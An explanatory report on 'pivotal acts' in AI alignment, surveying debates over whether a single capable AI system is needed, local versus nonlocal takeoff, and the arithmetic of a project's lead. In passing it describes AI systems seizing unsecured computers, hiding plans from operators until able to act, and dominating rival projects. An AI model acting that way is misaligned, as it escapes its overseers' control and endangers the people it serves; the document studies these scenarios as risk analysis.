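# Pivotal acts and uncoordinated AI systems: must one capable system exist?

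## What is a pivotal act, and what exactly is in question?

A pivotal act is an action that greatly raises the probability of a good long-run outcome for humanity. The term is used in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Most people who use it today mean something narrower, an action that stops other AI projects or systems from causing a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined the term in 2015, and it reached a wider audience after MIRI released a series of conversations between him and other researchers in 2021.

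Descriptions of pivotal acts usually feature one very powerful AI system carrying out one task for one group of people. Such a system may not be necessary, because many weaker systems, run by people who share no plan, might together make the world as safe as the powerful system would. Whether they could depends partly on facts about AI and partly on what counts as a pivotal act.

### Protection from other people's AI

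The idea of a pivotal act rests on the premise that a sufficiently advanced AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone. *The Problem*, an introduction for general readers, calls building such a superintelligent system lethally dangerous. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024, he put his own estimate of the existential threat above 50%. These figures are personal judgements, but they explain why some researchers plan for the worst case.

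Suppose the premise is right and one careful company builds a system that does only what its operators want. Its competitors still have their own hardware and staff, and can continue without its permission. The safe system's useful work doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous system built elsewhere. As long as any project could make the fatal mistake, either someone has to prevent it or every project has to avoid it.

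Researchers call this time the acute risk period. *Acute Risk Period*, a short wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, defines it broadly as the part of history when all of civilization could be destroyed, whether by nuclear war or by an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of humanity combined. An AGI is roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Discussions of pivotal acts usually leave out nuclear war and use the term for the time when some actor could build or release an AI that destroys the world.

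MIRI (2017) set out for its donors how the acute risk period might end, reasoning backward from the desired result. A good long-run future, it argued, requires a stable period in which people can improve their judgement and fully solve the alignment problem without hurrying. That requires ending the acute risk period, which in turn requires some technology that reduces the risk. MIRI believed the most likely way to get such a technology soon enough was to direct an AGI at a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. This would require "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities needed for those tasks, since MIRI expected additional capabilities to make alignment considerably harder. The developers would also need a large enough lead over their rivals to have time for safety work.

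The single capable system appears late in this chain. The earlier steps don't specify how many systems there are, and any technology or combination of technologies that ended the danger could lead to a stable period. MIRI presented the chain as its mainline scenario and added in a footnote that less probable routes also deserved some of the world's resources.

### Yudkowsky's definition

The original definition of a pivotal act appeared on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote background reading on alignment, and is now on the LessWrong wiki. Arbital's *Pivotal act* uses the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". By this standard, an action qualifies only if it changes the fate of civilization, which excludes improvements that later events would swamp.

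Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, which he defines tightly because people will have reasons to stretch it. He imagines a funder who worries about human extinction and offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant would rather write a paper they are certain to finish, such as one on robotic trucks and unemployment. When asked how the paper is relevant, the applicant replies that unemployment slows economic growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each link may hold, and the paper may even improve humanity's chances of survival. Yudkowsky still wants the term to exclude it, because a term that covers any action with some indirect benefit can't help people find the most important actions.

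The definition also changed over time. "Pivotal" at first covered every event that decides the long-run future, including the end of the world. Researchers then found that they had no precise term for winning moves alone, and by late 2021 they had restricted the word to good events that "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win". Arbital now uses "existential catastrophe" for the bad events.

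The second half of that formula means that a pivotal act need not solve the whole problem. In Yudkowsky's main example, the builders of an AI have kept it from modelling human minds in any detail, but it can design and build machinery at the molecular scale. Its operators have it build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, which is called uploading. They upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than ordinary people, so that each gets about 27 years of working time per calendar day. The researchers still have to solve the alignment problem, and they might fail. The act is pivotal anyway, because it gives them almost unlimited time to check their work, when they would otherwise be racing the rest of the world at equal speed.

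A theorem-proving oracle fails the same test. Yudkowsky describes an untrusted AI restricted to outputting proofs of theorems chosen in advance, written in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. The oracle may well be safe, but nobody knows how to save the world by learning that particular theorems have proofs. Yudkowsky thinks that any help it gave alignment research by advancing mathematics would hardly change the odds, because mathematical progress has many other inputs. He says MIRI would reclassify the oracle as a high research priority if somebody thought of a use for it that led directly to saving the world.

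He makes the same point with a deck of cards. A few aces stand for superintelligences, and many other cards stand for ordinary AI products such as chess programs and voice assistants. Somebody deals until a red ace (a good outcome) or a black ace (a bad one) turns up, or until some other card stops the game. A joker that kept any ace from ever appearing would decide the future, for better or worse. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, and the fifty uploads are meant to be such a card. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

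Arbital applies the standard to more familiar cases. Human intelligence enhancement counts if the best enhanced people become significantly smarter than anyone alive today. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not count. A unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies is borderline, as is a widely used gene therapy that raises everyone's IQ to at least 120.

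This standard applies to each contribution separately, which matters for the question of many weak systems. A card worth a single percentage point fails. Forty such cards would take the deck from 50% to 90%, but Yudkowsky does not discuss what to call the forty together. His objection to inputs into a large pool concerns the size of each input relative to the rest, not the value of the whole pool. He would presumably reply that small inputs seldom add up to a changed game. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim that the definition alone cannot establish.

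The literature on AI harm contains a parallel dispute. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes, which a very powerful AI sets off suddenly, with accumulative ones, in which many smaller AI risks weaken society's systems until a modest shock starts an irreversible collapse. If harm can build up this way, perhaps safety can too, but the parallel is imperfect because protection has to hold against every project that could build a lethal system, while a collapse may need only one weak point.

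### Broad and narrow usage

People who use the term disagree about how much it covers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on the safe use of AI systems that make predictions, applies it broadly to anything that substantially decreases the overall existential risk from AI. The paper considers several uses of such systems that don't require anyone to shut down a competitor. The first is producing AI safety research. Others are finding arguments that would persuade other developers to slow down or to join forces in one organization, and amassing money to fund safety work or to hire researchers away from making AI more powerful.

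In the narrow usage of the term, somebody uses powerful AI to take a unilateral action that greatly delays AI progress or limits who can build dangerous AI, for instance by destroying computing hardware. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an explainer from the volunteer project AISafety.info, calls this usage typical and adds that Yudkowsky meant the use of powerful AI to be part of the definition. That report is second-hand, and it fits poorly with Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts, which has a separate item for enhancing human intelligence that doesn't mention AI.

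The narrow and broad usages each include acts that the other excludes. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, Raemon (2022) complained that people were applying the term to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter answered that a delay can qualify if it comes with a way to turn the extra years into lasting safety. Six years are enough, for example, if a second plan is sure to succeed after that time. A pause that stops every rival project but ends with the alignment problem unsolved would therefore fail Yudkowsky's test, while the fifty uploads pass it before they have stopped anyone.

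Another commenter proposed dropping the term, arguing that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions, pushes people towards heroic schemes, and rests on the assumption that many small changes generally fail to add up. A defender of the concept replied that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future without major deliberate actions. One participant took a middle position, arguing that many vague plans would fail even in combination, but that a plan need not succeed alone if it belongs to a set that could work together.

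People also disagree about who performs a pivotal act. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who prefers to speak of pivotal processes with many participants, writes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a pivotal act comes from a "single agent-like entity", which may be a person, an institution or an AI system. A personal wiki's entry *Pivotal act* offers a guess at the meaning, with a question mark after "single entity".

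Johannes Mayer rejects the restriction in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023). He counts as pivotal any act that takes humanity out of the danger zone and into a position from which it can flourish. A global institution that regulated AI effectively would qualify. So would eating ten bananas in a minute, if that somehow kept a misaligned AGI from ever running. He also describes a clear article that spreads easily and teaches everyone who reads it enough about alignment that they never build a misaligned AGI by accident. The readers' understanding would then control the danger, with no central body in charge. This example depends on Mayer's stated assumption that nobody wants to build such a system on purpose. It is also not quite a case of many independent contributions, because all the effects come from one article by one author.

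Whether a pivotal act has occurred can depend on how the term is defined. In an invented example, thirty AI research assistants work for thirty laboratories. None could solve the alignment problem alone, but each finds a piece of the solution, and the laboratories publish the pieces. Engineers elsewhere put them together, and after some years the ordinary way of building a powerful AI is also safe. The chance of a good future has risen from one in ten to nine in ten.

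On the broad usage, the assistants have together done what a pivotal act would do, and no single system had to be capable of it. On the narrow usage, no pivotal act has taken place, because nobody has stopped a rival project and a reckless developer can still ignore the published method. On Critch's single-entity reading, nothing the thirty assistants achieve can count as a pivotal act, because they are not one entity. That reading settles the question by definition, so it helps to speak instead of the pivotal outcome, which is the safer state of the world that a pivotal act would produce, however it comes about.

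### The claim under test

Much of this debate assumes that if a pivotal act is possible, some single system is capable of it. This wording is a reconstruction. MIRI's reasoning comes close to this assumption in practice, but as a forecast about the most likely route. Mayer's case of distributed control comes close to denying it, though without mentioning weaker AI systems.

In this report, a capable system is a single AI system that could carry out a pivotal act if directed to, using the resources its operators have. The same software might be capable when run by a government with laboratories and factories but not when run on a hobbyist's computer. Refuting the claim that such a system must exist would require describing a world where no system meets this standard but the existing systems could still bring about the pivotal outcome between them.

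"Single" also needs a definition. When a commenter complained that the word "act" wrongly suggests one action, Mayer replied that any sequence of actions, such as doing X, then Y, then Z, can be given one name, ω. This is harmless for actions, but doing the same for systems would make the claim that one capable system must exist trivially true, since any collection of AI systems could be named and counted as one. There has to be a reason to treat several systems as one, and the natural candidate is how much they coordinate.

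The claim also runs together three questions that can have different answers.

*Must the system exist?* A capable system could exist without being used to protect the world. It might sit idle, or its owners might use it for something else, and the world would be no safer. Weaker systems might also do all the protective work while it existed. Whether such a system must exist may depend on how AI develops. In a local takeoff, one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, so a capable system is easy to imagine. In a nonlocal takeoff, capability grows across many projects without any of them pulling far ahead.

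A system can be capable in the required sense and still depend on a good deal of help. In MIRI's scenario, the AGI automates a limited set of technical tasks and people put the results to use. Mayer's regulating institution would need inspectors, courts and the cooperation of governments. Evidence that a pivotal act would involve many participants therefore does not by itself show that the act could be done without a capable system.

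Arbital's example of enhanced human intelligence suggests that a pivotal act does not require an AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about what it calls existential safety systems, which would monitor for threats to human existence and intervene against them. It says AI is "not strictly speaking necessary" for building one, although it could help greatly with large amounts of data and with judgements that are costly for people to make at scale. The main reply is that doing without AI may take too long. A comment under *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* grants that people could develop advanced nanotechnology, a common ingredient of proposed pivotal acts, without AGI, and recommends spending heavily on the attempt. The commenter still guesses that misaligned AGI would destroy humanity first. If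 that guess is right, a capable AI is necessary only because time is short, and anything that slowed AI development would weaken the case that one is needed.

### Independence, indirect interaction and acting in concert

"Uncoordinated" can describe quite different situations, and the claim is easier to defend in some of them than in others.

Systems are fully independent when nothing one does affects what another does. For example, households in different towns might each install a smoke alarm without knowing of one another. Deaths from fire would fall across the country, and the total benefit would be the sum of many separate benefits.

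Systems interact indirectly when they affect one another through prices, published results or a shared environment, but without a shared plan. When wheat becomes expensive, farmers plant more of it, which eases the shortage even though no farmer set out to end it. The thirty research assistants interact indirectly if each laboratory chooses its next problem based on what the others publish and nobody assigns the work.

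Systems act in concert when they choose their actions as parts of a shared plan, as movers do when they lift a piano on the count of three. They can arrive at such a plan through communication or common control. Ten thousand copies of a model that all take orders from one company act in concert, and there is a good case for counting them as one system when testing the claim. Systems also act in concert when they deliberately match their choices without communicating. For example, two friends who lose each other in a crowd may both walk to the main entrance because each thinks the other will expect it. An observer who looked only for messages would mistake their choices for independent decisions.

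## What separates a local takeoff from a nonlocal one?

Coordination among AI systems matters most when several of them are comparably strong. If one system can overpower all the others, it makes little difference whether the others share a plan. The number of comparably strong systems depends on how capability spreads during the takeoff, the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is local if one project pulls far ahead of the rest, and nonlocal if none does.

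Locality and speed are separate properties of a takeoff, though they are easy to confuse. If ten companies each doubled the capability of their systems every month, and each quickly copied or bought what the others discovered, the takeoff would be extremely fast but nonlocal. A takeoff would be gradual but local if a government bought most of the world's advanced chips, kept its research secret and improved its system steadily for twenty years while its rivals stagnated.

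*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, treats a takeoff's speed and its distribution across projects as separate variables. In its model, AI can improve itself explosively while every project accelerates at the same rate, so that none can pull ahead. The model still links the two variables indirectly, because a fast takeoff would probably speed up AI development more than it speeds up the spread of discoveries through human society. This would help a leader stay ahead, though the size of the effect is highly uncertain.

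Gradual progress can also be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. The article compares this path to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden steps.

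### Yudkowsky's single system and Hanson's economy

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether an AI takeoff would be local in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they debated it again in person in June 2011, and MIRI published the collected exchange as a book in 2013. "Foom" means the fast, local rise that Yudkowsky expects. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as putting its timescale at "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". At the end, one AI would be far smarter than anything else and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

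Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) bases this expectation on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the methods it uses to make improvements. The essay compares two investors. One holds a fixed sum in bonds and spends the interest, so the total return y grows linearly with time t, as y = mt, where m is the rate of return. The other reinvests the interest, so y grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the amount already accumulated (dy/dt = my). Human researchers resemble the first investor because their knowledge grows while their brains stay the same, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would resemble the second.

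Yudkowsky concluded that such a process should either peter out or explode. A gentle rise would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely. A commenter objected that the equation contains no special value of m at which slow growth becomes fast, so nobody can use it to predict timing without estimating m. The objection seems right about the equation. Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could predict a takeoff's course quantitatively with mathematics, because bottlenecks, insights and sudden gains in resources would alter it.

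In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI running on a thousand processors is improving so slowly that its planned changes will take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet or legally rents more computing power. Yudkowsky suggests that 10,000 times as much computing power might make the AI improve itself only ten times faster. Even so, the fifty years would shrink to five, and each later improvement would run on all the new hardware and help produce the next one.

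None of this makes the explosion local, since many AIs could improve in the same way at the same time. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) argues that the country with the most knowledge doesn't pull further and further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. Human ancestors, by contrast, pulled further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because genetic improvements in one line could not pass into the other. Whether a takeoff is local depends largely on whether improvements to AI spread like industrial knowledge or stay where they arose, like those genetic improvements.

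Yudkowsky describes an extreme case of each kind. In the local case, a few leading projects keep most of their research secret, and their systems' designs differ so much that one project can hardly use another's improvements. One project finds a basic algorithm that the others lack, and its AI begins a self-sustaining series of improvements. A seven-day lead can then become a huge technological gap, because the most powerful advances arrive in a burst near the end. The leading AI could shut down its competitors or restrict their growth.

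In the nonlocal case, which Yudkowsky calls global, many projects have AIs similar enough to trade improvements freely. Each system gets most of its progress from the others or from published research. An innovator earns more by selling a discovery than by hoarding it. Projects that fall behind catch up easily, and by the time one project has solved 90% of a hard problem, another has solved 88% of it. The result is a lot of trade but no global coordination.

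Yudkowsky leans towards the local case, mainly because he expects very large returns when an AI uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. His example, which he considers too extreme to be plausible, is a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it. A competitor would be unlikely to find the same trick within those five seconds, however open the field had been beforehand. He also conceded to Hanson that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared algorithms, which moved him significantly towards taking the nonlocal case seriously. He added that policy might decide the matter if the two outcomes are closely balanced, since a well-funded project could gain a lead in a field that would otherwise stay level.

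Hanson doubts that one project could outgrow the world. He sees intelligence as the ability to do many mental tasks, each using many specialized components. A much better mind would need better versions of thousands of components, which is more innovation than a small team can produce. If better software helps the team write better software, it should help competitors nearly as much. A project that isolates itself also gives up the revenue and outside ideas that would help it grow. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson compares the local scenario to a comic-book plot about a super-villain and says high-level architecture made only a modest difference to performance in sixty years of AI research.

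Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) names three rare things that the local scenario seems to need together: very uneven jumps in technology, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. If these occur independently, the combination is very rare. A reader replied that the first two are probably correlated, because an AI that could improve itself would also advance quickly. That reply weakens the case against a jump, but it doesn't explain how one project could keep the technology secret.

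In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson also pointed out that the impressive new AI models had done almost no self-improvement. This was a reason not to treat those models as the start of a foom, but it is not a reason to say the same of the systems of 2026.

Hanson's position shows why speed and locality need separate names. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, he expects an AI economy to double every few weeks or months, compared with about every fifteen years for today's economy. But he disputes that any one project would capture the growth.

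### Christiano's continuous takeoff and Drexler's services

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also rejects the idea that the world needs a pivotal act, expects AI to improve itself dramatically but without a sudden jump. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this view at length in writing.

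Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one. That earlier system would already transform the world, giving its users almost as much economic growth and military power as the later system could. Whoever builds the later system will therefore face rivals who already have most of its advantages.

Yudkowsky accepts that there will be earlier and weaker systems but denies that their effects must be nearly as large as those of later ones. He suggests that no company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's value. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, added only a little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength. Some abilities are also of little use until they are complete. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of its plans from its operators has reason to wait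 to act until it can hide all of them.

Yudkowsky and Christiano draw different lessons from human evolution. Yudkowsky stresses that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have far less than 10% of humans' effect on the planet. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could rise suddenly as a by-product. He expects useful abilities to rise more smoothly in AI because engineers will aim directly at usefulness. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that a small change to a design can open up many new abilities at once. Christiano has explained why the earlier leap might not recur, but he has not established that AI designs contain no similar leap.

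Even if Christiano is right about smooth progress, the takeoff could still be local. Locality depends on the gap between projects, and a project whose capability rises smoothly for five years can still end up far ahead if its rivals improve more slowly. The argument for a nonlocal takeoff therefore also requires competitors to invest heavily and stay close behind. Christiano has acknowledged that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, though he doubts that a company could.

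Eric Drexler questions whether advanced AI will be one general system. In his model of comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing software. Drexler expects specialized systems to do each task better before any single system can do all of them. These services would also automate AI research, with some generating ideas, others running experiments and others building new services. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on a personal wiki, summarizes this as self-improvement by all the services together, with no single agent that improves itself. The page lists Drexler's answer to whether one project could get massively ahead as "No?".

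A takeoff can be spread across many AI systems but concentrated in one project. For example, one company might run ten thousand services that improve one another and refuse to let anyone else use them. Because the company would control all the services, they could also count as one capable system. Drexler's model gives a reason to doubt that a single all-purpose AI will appear, but it does not by itself rule out a dominant developer.

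### The arithmetic of a lead

The same lead in months can give a project a very small or a very large advantage, depending on the pace of progress. Suppose that capability doubles every d months and that the second-best project follows the same path exactly L months behind the leader. The leader's capability doubles L/d times in those L months, so the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival.

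| Lead (L) | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.19 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.26 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

A four-month lead makes the leader about a quarter more capable than its rival if capability doubles every year, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. Yudkowsky's seven-day lead would make the leader 128 times as capable if capability doubled every day.

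These figures depend on the strong assumptions that both projects improve at the same pace and that one AI can meaningfully be called twice as capable as another. Doubling a test score, for example, need not double a system's ability to run a factory or stop a hostile project. The most important assumption is that the lead in months persists while progress speeds up, which requires that nothing leaks and the rival finds no shortcut.

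If that assumption fails, faster progress may not widen the gap. Suppose the doubling time falls from twelve months to one, and the lead shrinks in the same proportion, from four months to about ten days. The leader is still only 1.26 times as capable as its rival. The gap widens only if the lead shrinks by a smaller proportion than the doubling time.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

A large enough lead would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world if it chose to. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even a gradual takeoff could produce one. He was not predicting that the leader would take over the world. A project with an aligned AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects, which would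 be a pivotal act in the narrow sense.

Kokotajlo grants Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, then considers how much a thirty-year lead would have mattered in the past. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He borrows Elo ratings from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time, and guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. The comparison is rough, since a modern army sent back in time would soon run out of fuel and parts from its own era. If a thirty-year lead was still enough to win, then at ten to a hundred times the speed, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough too.

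Leads of that length are common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought an AI project could protect one. Investors or a government could support the project for years while it kept its discoveries secret. He expected spying to become only a little faster than today, because people and institutions would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. The leader could use every public discovery as well as its own private ones, so it would not have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. He estimated at least a 30% chance that some project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff.

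In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 ideas a year, the rival needs three years to catch up. If everyone innovates ten times faster, the rival discovers 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300-idea lead lasts less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

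Kokotajlo explains the mistake with two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. As both accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. This corresponds to a world in which every project hoards all its ideas, as the lead formula assumes. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research, it is as if a strong wind pushed both cars equally and supplied most of their acceleration. The distance between them grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

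He concluded that his original argument was wrong and that a decisive lead is harder to keep the more widely a takeoff is distributed. He still thought a single corporation could probably gain such a lead if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also imagined a company using lobbying and activism, aided by its technology, to gain control of a powerful government without having to defeat it in a war.

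Davidson questioned whether time is the right measure of a project's lead, since the ability to dominate others might depend on how many extra ideas the project has. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and acknowledged that his model was crude. The choice of measure affects how a leader's power changes, because shared progress automatically shrinks a lead in time, while a lead in ideas can grow slightly even as rivals come closer to catching up. A few secret ideas could also be decisive if one of them were an effective way to disable other projects.

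### How to read leads, lags and AI-driven research

A close race among AI companies would weaken Kokotajlo's argument, but only up to a point. If a different company released the best model every two months, no released model would be more than about two months ahead, half the shortest lead Kokotajlo thought might be decisive. By the lead formula, a two-month lead would make a project about 12% more capable than its rival if capability doubled every year, and four times as capable if it doubled every month.

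Such a race would be evidence against the idea that one developer already has a lasting lead and needs only to preserve it. It would be weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the winner may be only a week ahead before its AI takes off. Public rankings also depend on when companies release their models, so a company could keep a much better system private for months without it appearing in the rankings.

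Open models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, provide evidence about how quickly capability spreads. If open models trailed the best private ones by four months, an ability that gave one company an advantage in January would be widely available by May. If capability also doubled every four months, the best system would be about twice as capable as the best open one.

Any such lag reflects business decisions as well as technology. Open developers could stop releasing their best models, and leading companies could publish less, as Kokotajlo expected them to do early in a takeoff. Access to a model also does not provide the computing power to run millions of copies, so two projects with identical software may differ greatly in what they can do, and only one might have a capable system.

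The speed of a takeoff depends partly on whether AI research feeds back strongly enough to accelerate itself. Better AI can speed up research, but each further improvement may be harder to find. A simple extension of Yudkowsky's equation models this as dy/dt = my^p, where y is capability, m is a positive constant, and p measures how strongly existing capability contributes to further progress. If p is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if p is less than 1, each takes longer.

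Evidence that p exceeds 1 would support a fast takeoff, but it would not settle whether the takeoff was local, because the same feedback might operate in every major laboratory. In the lead formula, the feedback determines how d changes, while secrecy, spying and trade strongly affect L. Faster research also would not imply that an AI was redesigning itself without human help. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases in which humans still do almost all the work.

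The source of the feedback also affects how local a takeoff is. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes improvements in software, in chip technology and in chip production. A feedback loop confined to software could run inside one company that already had enough computers. One that included chip production would need factories, equipment makers and energy suppliers, so it would probably involve many organizations and give rivals more time to respond. A single owner could still control the essential parts, but keeping the process secret would be much harder.

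### Where a capable system would appear

In a local takeoff, a capable system appears early, almost by definition. The leading AI is so far ahead that its operators could use it to find and stop dangerous projects, provided they could direct it. The claim that some single system must be capable of a pivotal act then easily holds.

A nonlocal takeoff could produce many systems capable of a pivotal act, or none, depending on the kind of act. Stopping a rival requires an advantage over that rival, and if thirty projects are equally strong, none may have one. Designing a machine to scan and run human brains, as in Yudkowsky's example of the uploaded researchers, requires a certain absolute level of ability, which all thirty projects might reach at about the same time.

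The claim is most contested if capability is spread so thinly that no system could perform either kind of act. Yudkowsky thought that safety efforts could partly succeed in a nonlocal world. If one AI in a million cared about human beings and they all cooperated, he thought people might receive a millionth of the universe, which is still an enormous amount. This holds only if the other AIs respect that share. If a single hostile system could kill everyone, a few friendly ones would not be enough unless they could stop it. Whether weak systems could together provide that protection depends on how their contributions combine.

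## Why might one system have to be capable enough by itself?

Yudkowsky argues that only an extremely powerful AI could protect the world from every dangerous project. He explained his reasoning in a September 2021 text chat with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher, about how hard alignment will be. He wrote a fuller version in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone.

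Yudkowsky asked readers not to present anything he told Ngo as his main argument, since he had chosen his answers to suit Ngo's questions. The steps below reconstruct the argument from both texts.

### The argument in five steps

1. Soon after one project can build an AI that could destroy the world, other projects will be able to do the same.
2. Stopping all of them takes great power.
3. People cannot stop them without AI, because if they could, they could do it today.
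4. Some AI system must therefore do what people cannot.
5. A system that can do this is also powerful enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong.

The argument begins with how quickly AGI would spread. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, even in the best case, only a few projects would have AGI for three months to two years. During that time, they could all choose not to make their systems strong enough to destroy the world. After that, too many others would have the code, and one of them would make its system that strong. In *AGI Ruin*, he guesses that five more projects will be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can. Later projects could also be smaller, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky thinks that if every large company held back, this would only delay the disaster unless hardware and software progress stopped completely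 worldwide.

Stopping one rival is not enough. Yudkowsky's usual example of a careless developer is Facebook's AI laboratory, but he adds that if somebody stopped Facebook, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later. Whoever protects the world has to deal with many people who don't want to be stopped and have roughly the same abilities as the protector.

Yudkowsky thinks people need AI for this because, as he told Ngo, if the task did not require superintelligence, "we could go do that thing right now", and he knew of nothing people could do that would be enough. But people don't do everything they can. Governments could close the factories that make advanced chips if enough of them wanted to. The fact that they haven't is evidence about what they want as well as what they can do.

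An AI that succeeded where people had failed would have to know something they don't, at the least that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. Yudkowsky infers that people could not make the AI's plan safe by checking it first, because they could not foresee all its effects in a world that nobody fully understands. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, as with a crossword. He accepts this for mathematical proofs, which a machine can verify, but not for any plan to save the world.

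Such a system would be dangerous because the ability to solve one hard problem usually brings other abilities with it. Yudkowsky compares this to driving. A system that learns to drive red cars well can also drive blue ones, because both tasks use the same skills. He expects that an AI able to design the machines for a pivotal act could also design weapons. Its builders would have to make it safe even though it could kill everyone, much as engineers must actively keep a nuclear reactor from melting down.

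### Why there would be no weak pivotal acts

A weak pivotal act would avoid this problem by ending the danger with an AI that is safe simply because it is weak. Yudkowsky says that nobody has found such an act because none exists, and that there was never any reason to expect one. He points out that a sponge is safe, but building one does not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Similarly, he says that using GPT-4 to post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter might improve public debate but would not stop anybody from building a dangerous AI.

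Yudkowsky often responds to modest proposals by asking why people don't start on them now, without AI. Later in 2021, he discussed one such proposal with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who is more optimistic than he is. Shah had mentioned that AI could help with literature reviews. Yudkowsky replied that if this were enough to prevent extinction, somebody should already be spending at least $50 million on literature reviews. Shah thought it might be reasonable to spend the money on good assistants, but agreed that this was not the important case.

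Yudkowsky's question helps expose weak proposals, but it doesn't account for what AI could add through quantity alone. At $100,000 each, $50 million pays 500 people for a year. If software could do the same work for a thousandth of the price, the money would buy as much work as 500,000 people could do in that year. No copy would be cleverer than a person, but together the copies could do more work than anyone could hire people to do. So "people could do it now" is false for some tasks that don't need a brilliant system, though this doesn't show that any amount of ordinary research would end the danger.

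Yudkowsky doesn't think every superhuman ability is dangerous. He imagined aliens offering an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He thought a fairly safe AI might be enough for that. It would memorize a vast number of simple patterns in proofs and search very deeply through combinations of them, without understanding mathematics as people do. He was unsure this would work, and, as with the theorem-proving oracle, nobody knows of a proof that would save the world.

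Ngo suggested a more useful task, making progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky answered that this would require an AI to write code for other AIs and model human psychology in great detail. He considered both more dangerous than designing molecular machines. He also thought science in general was riskier than proving theorems, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to test them. He agreed that an AI would be safer if it only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run, but he could see no pivotal act that needed only this ability.

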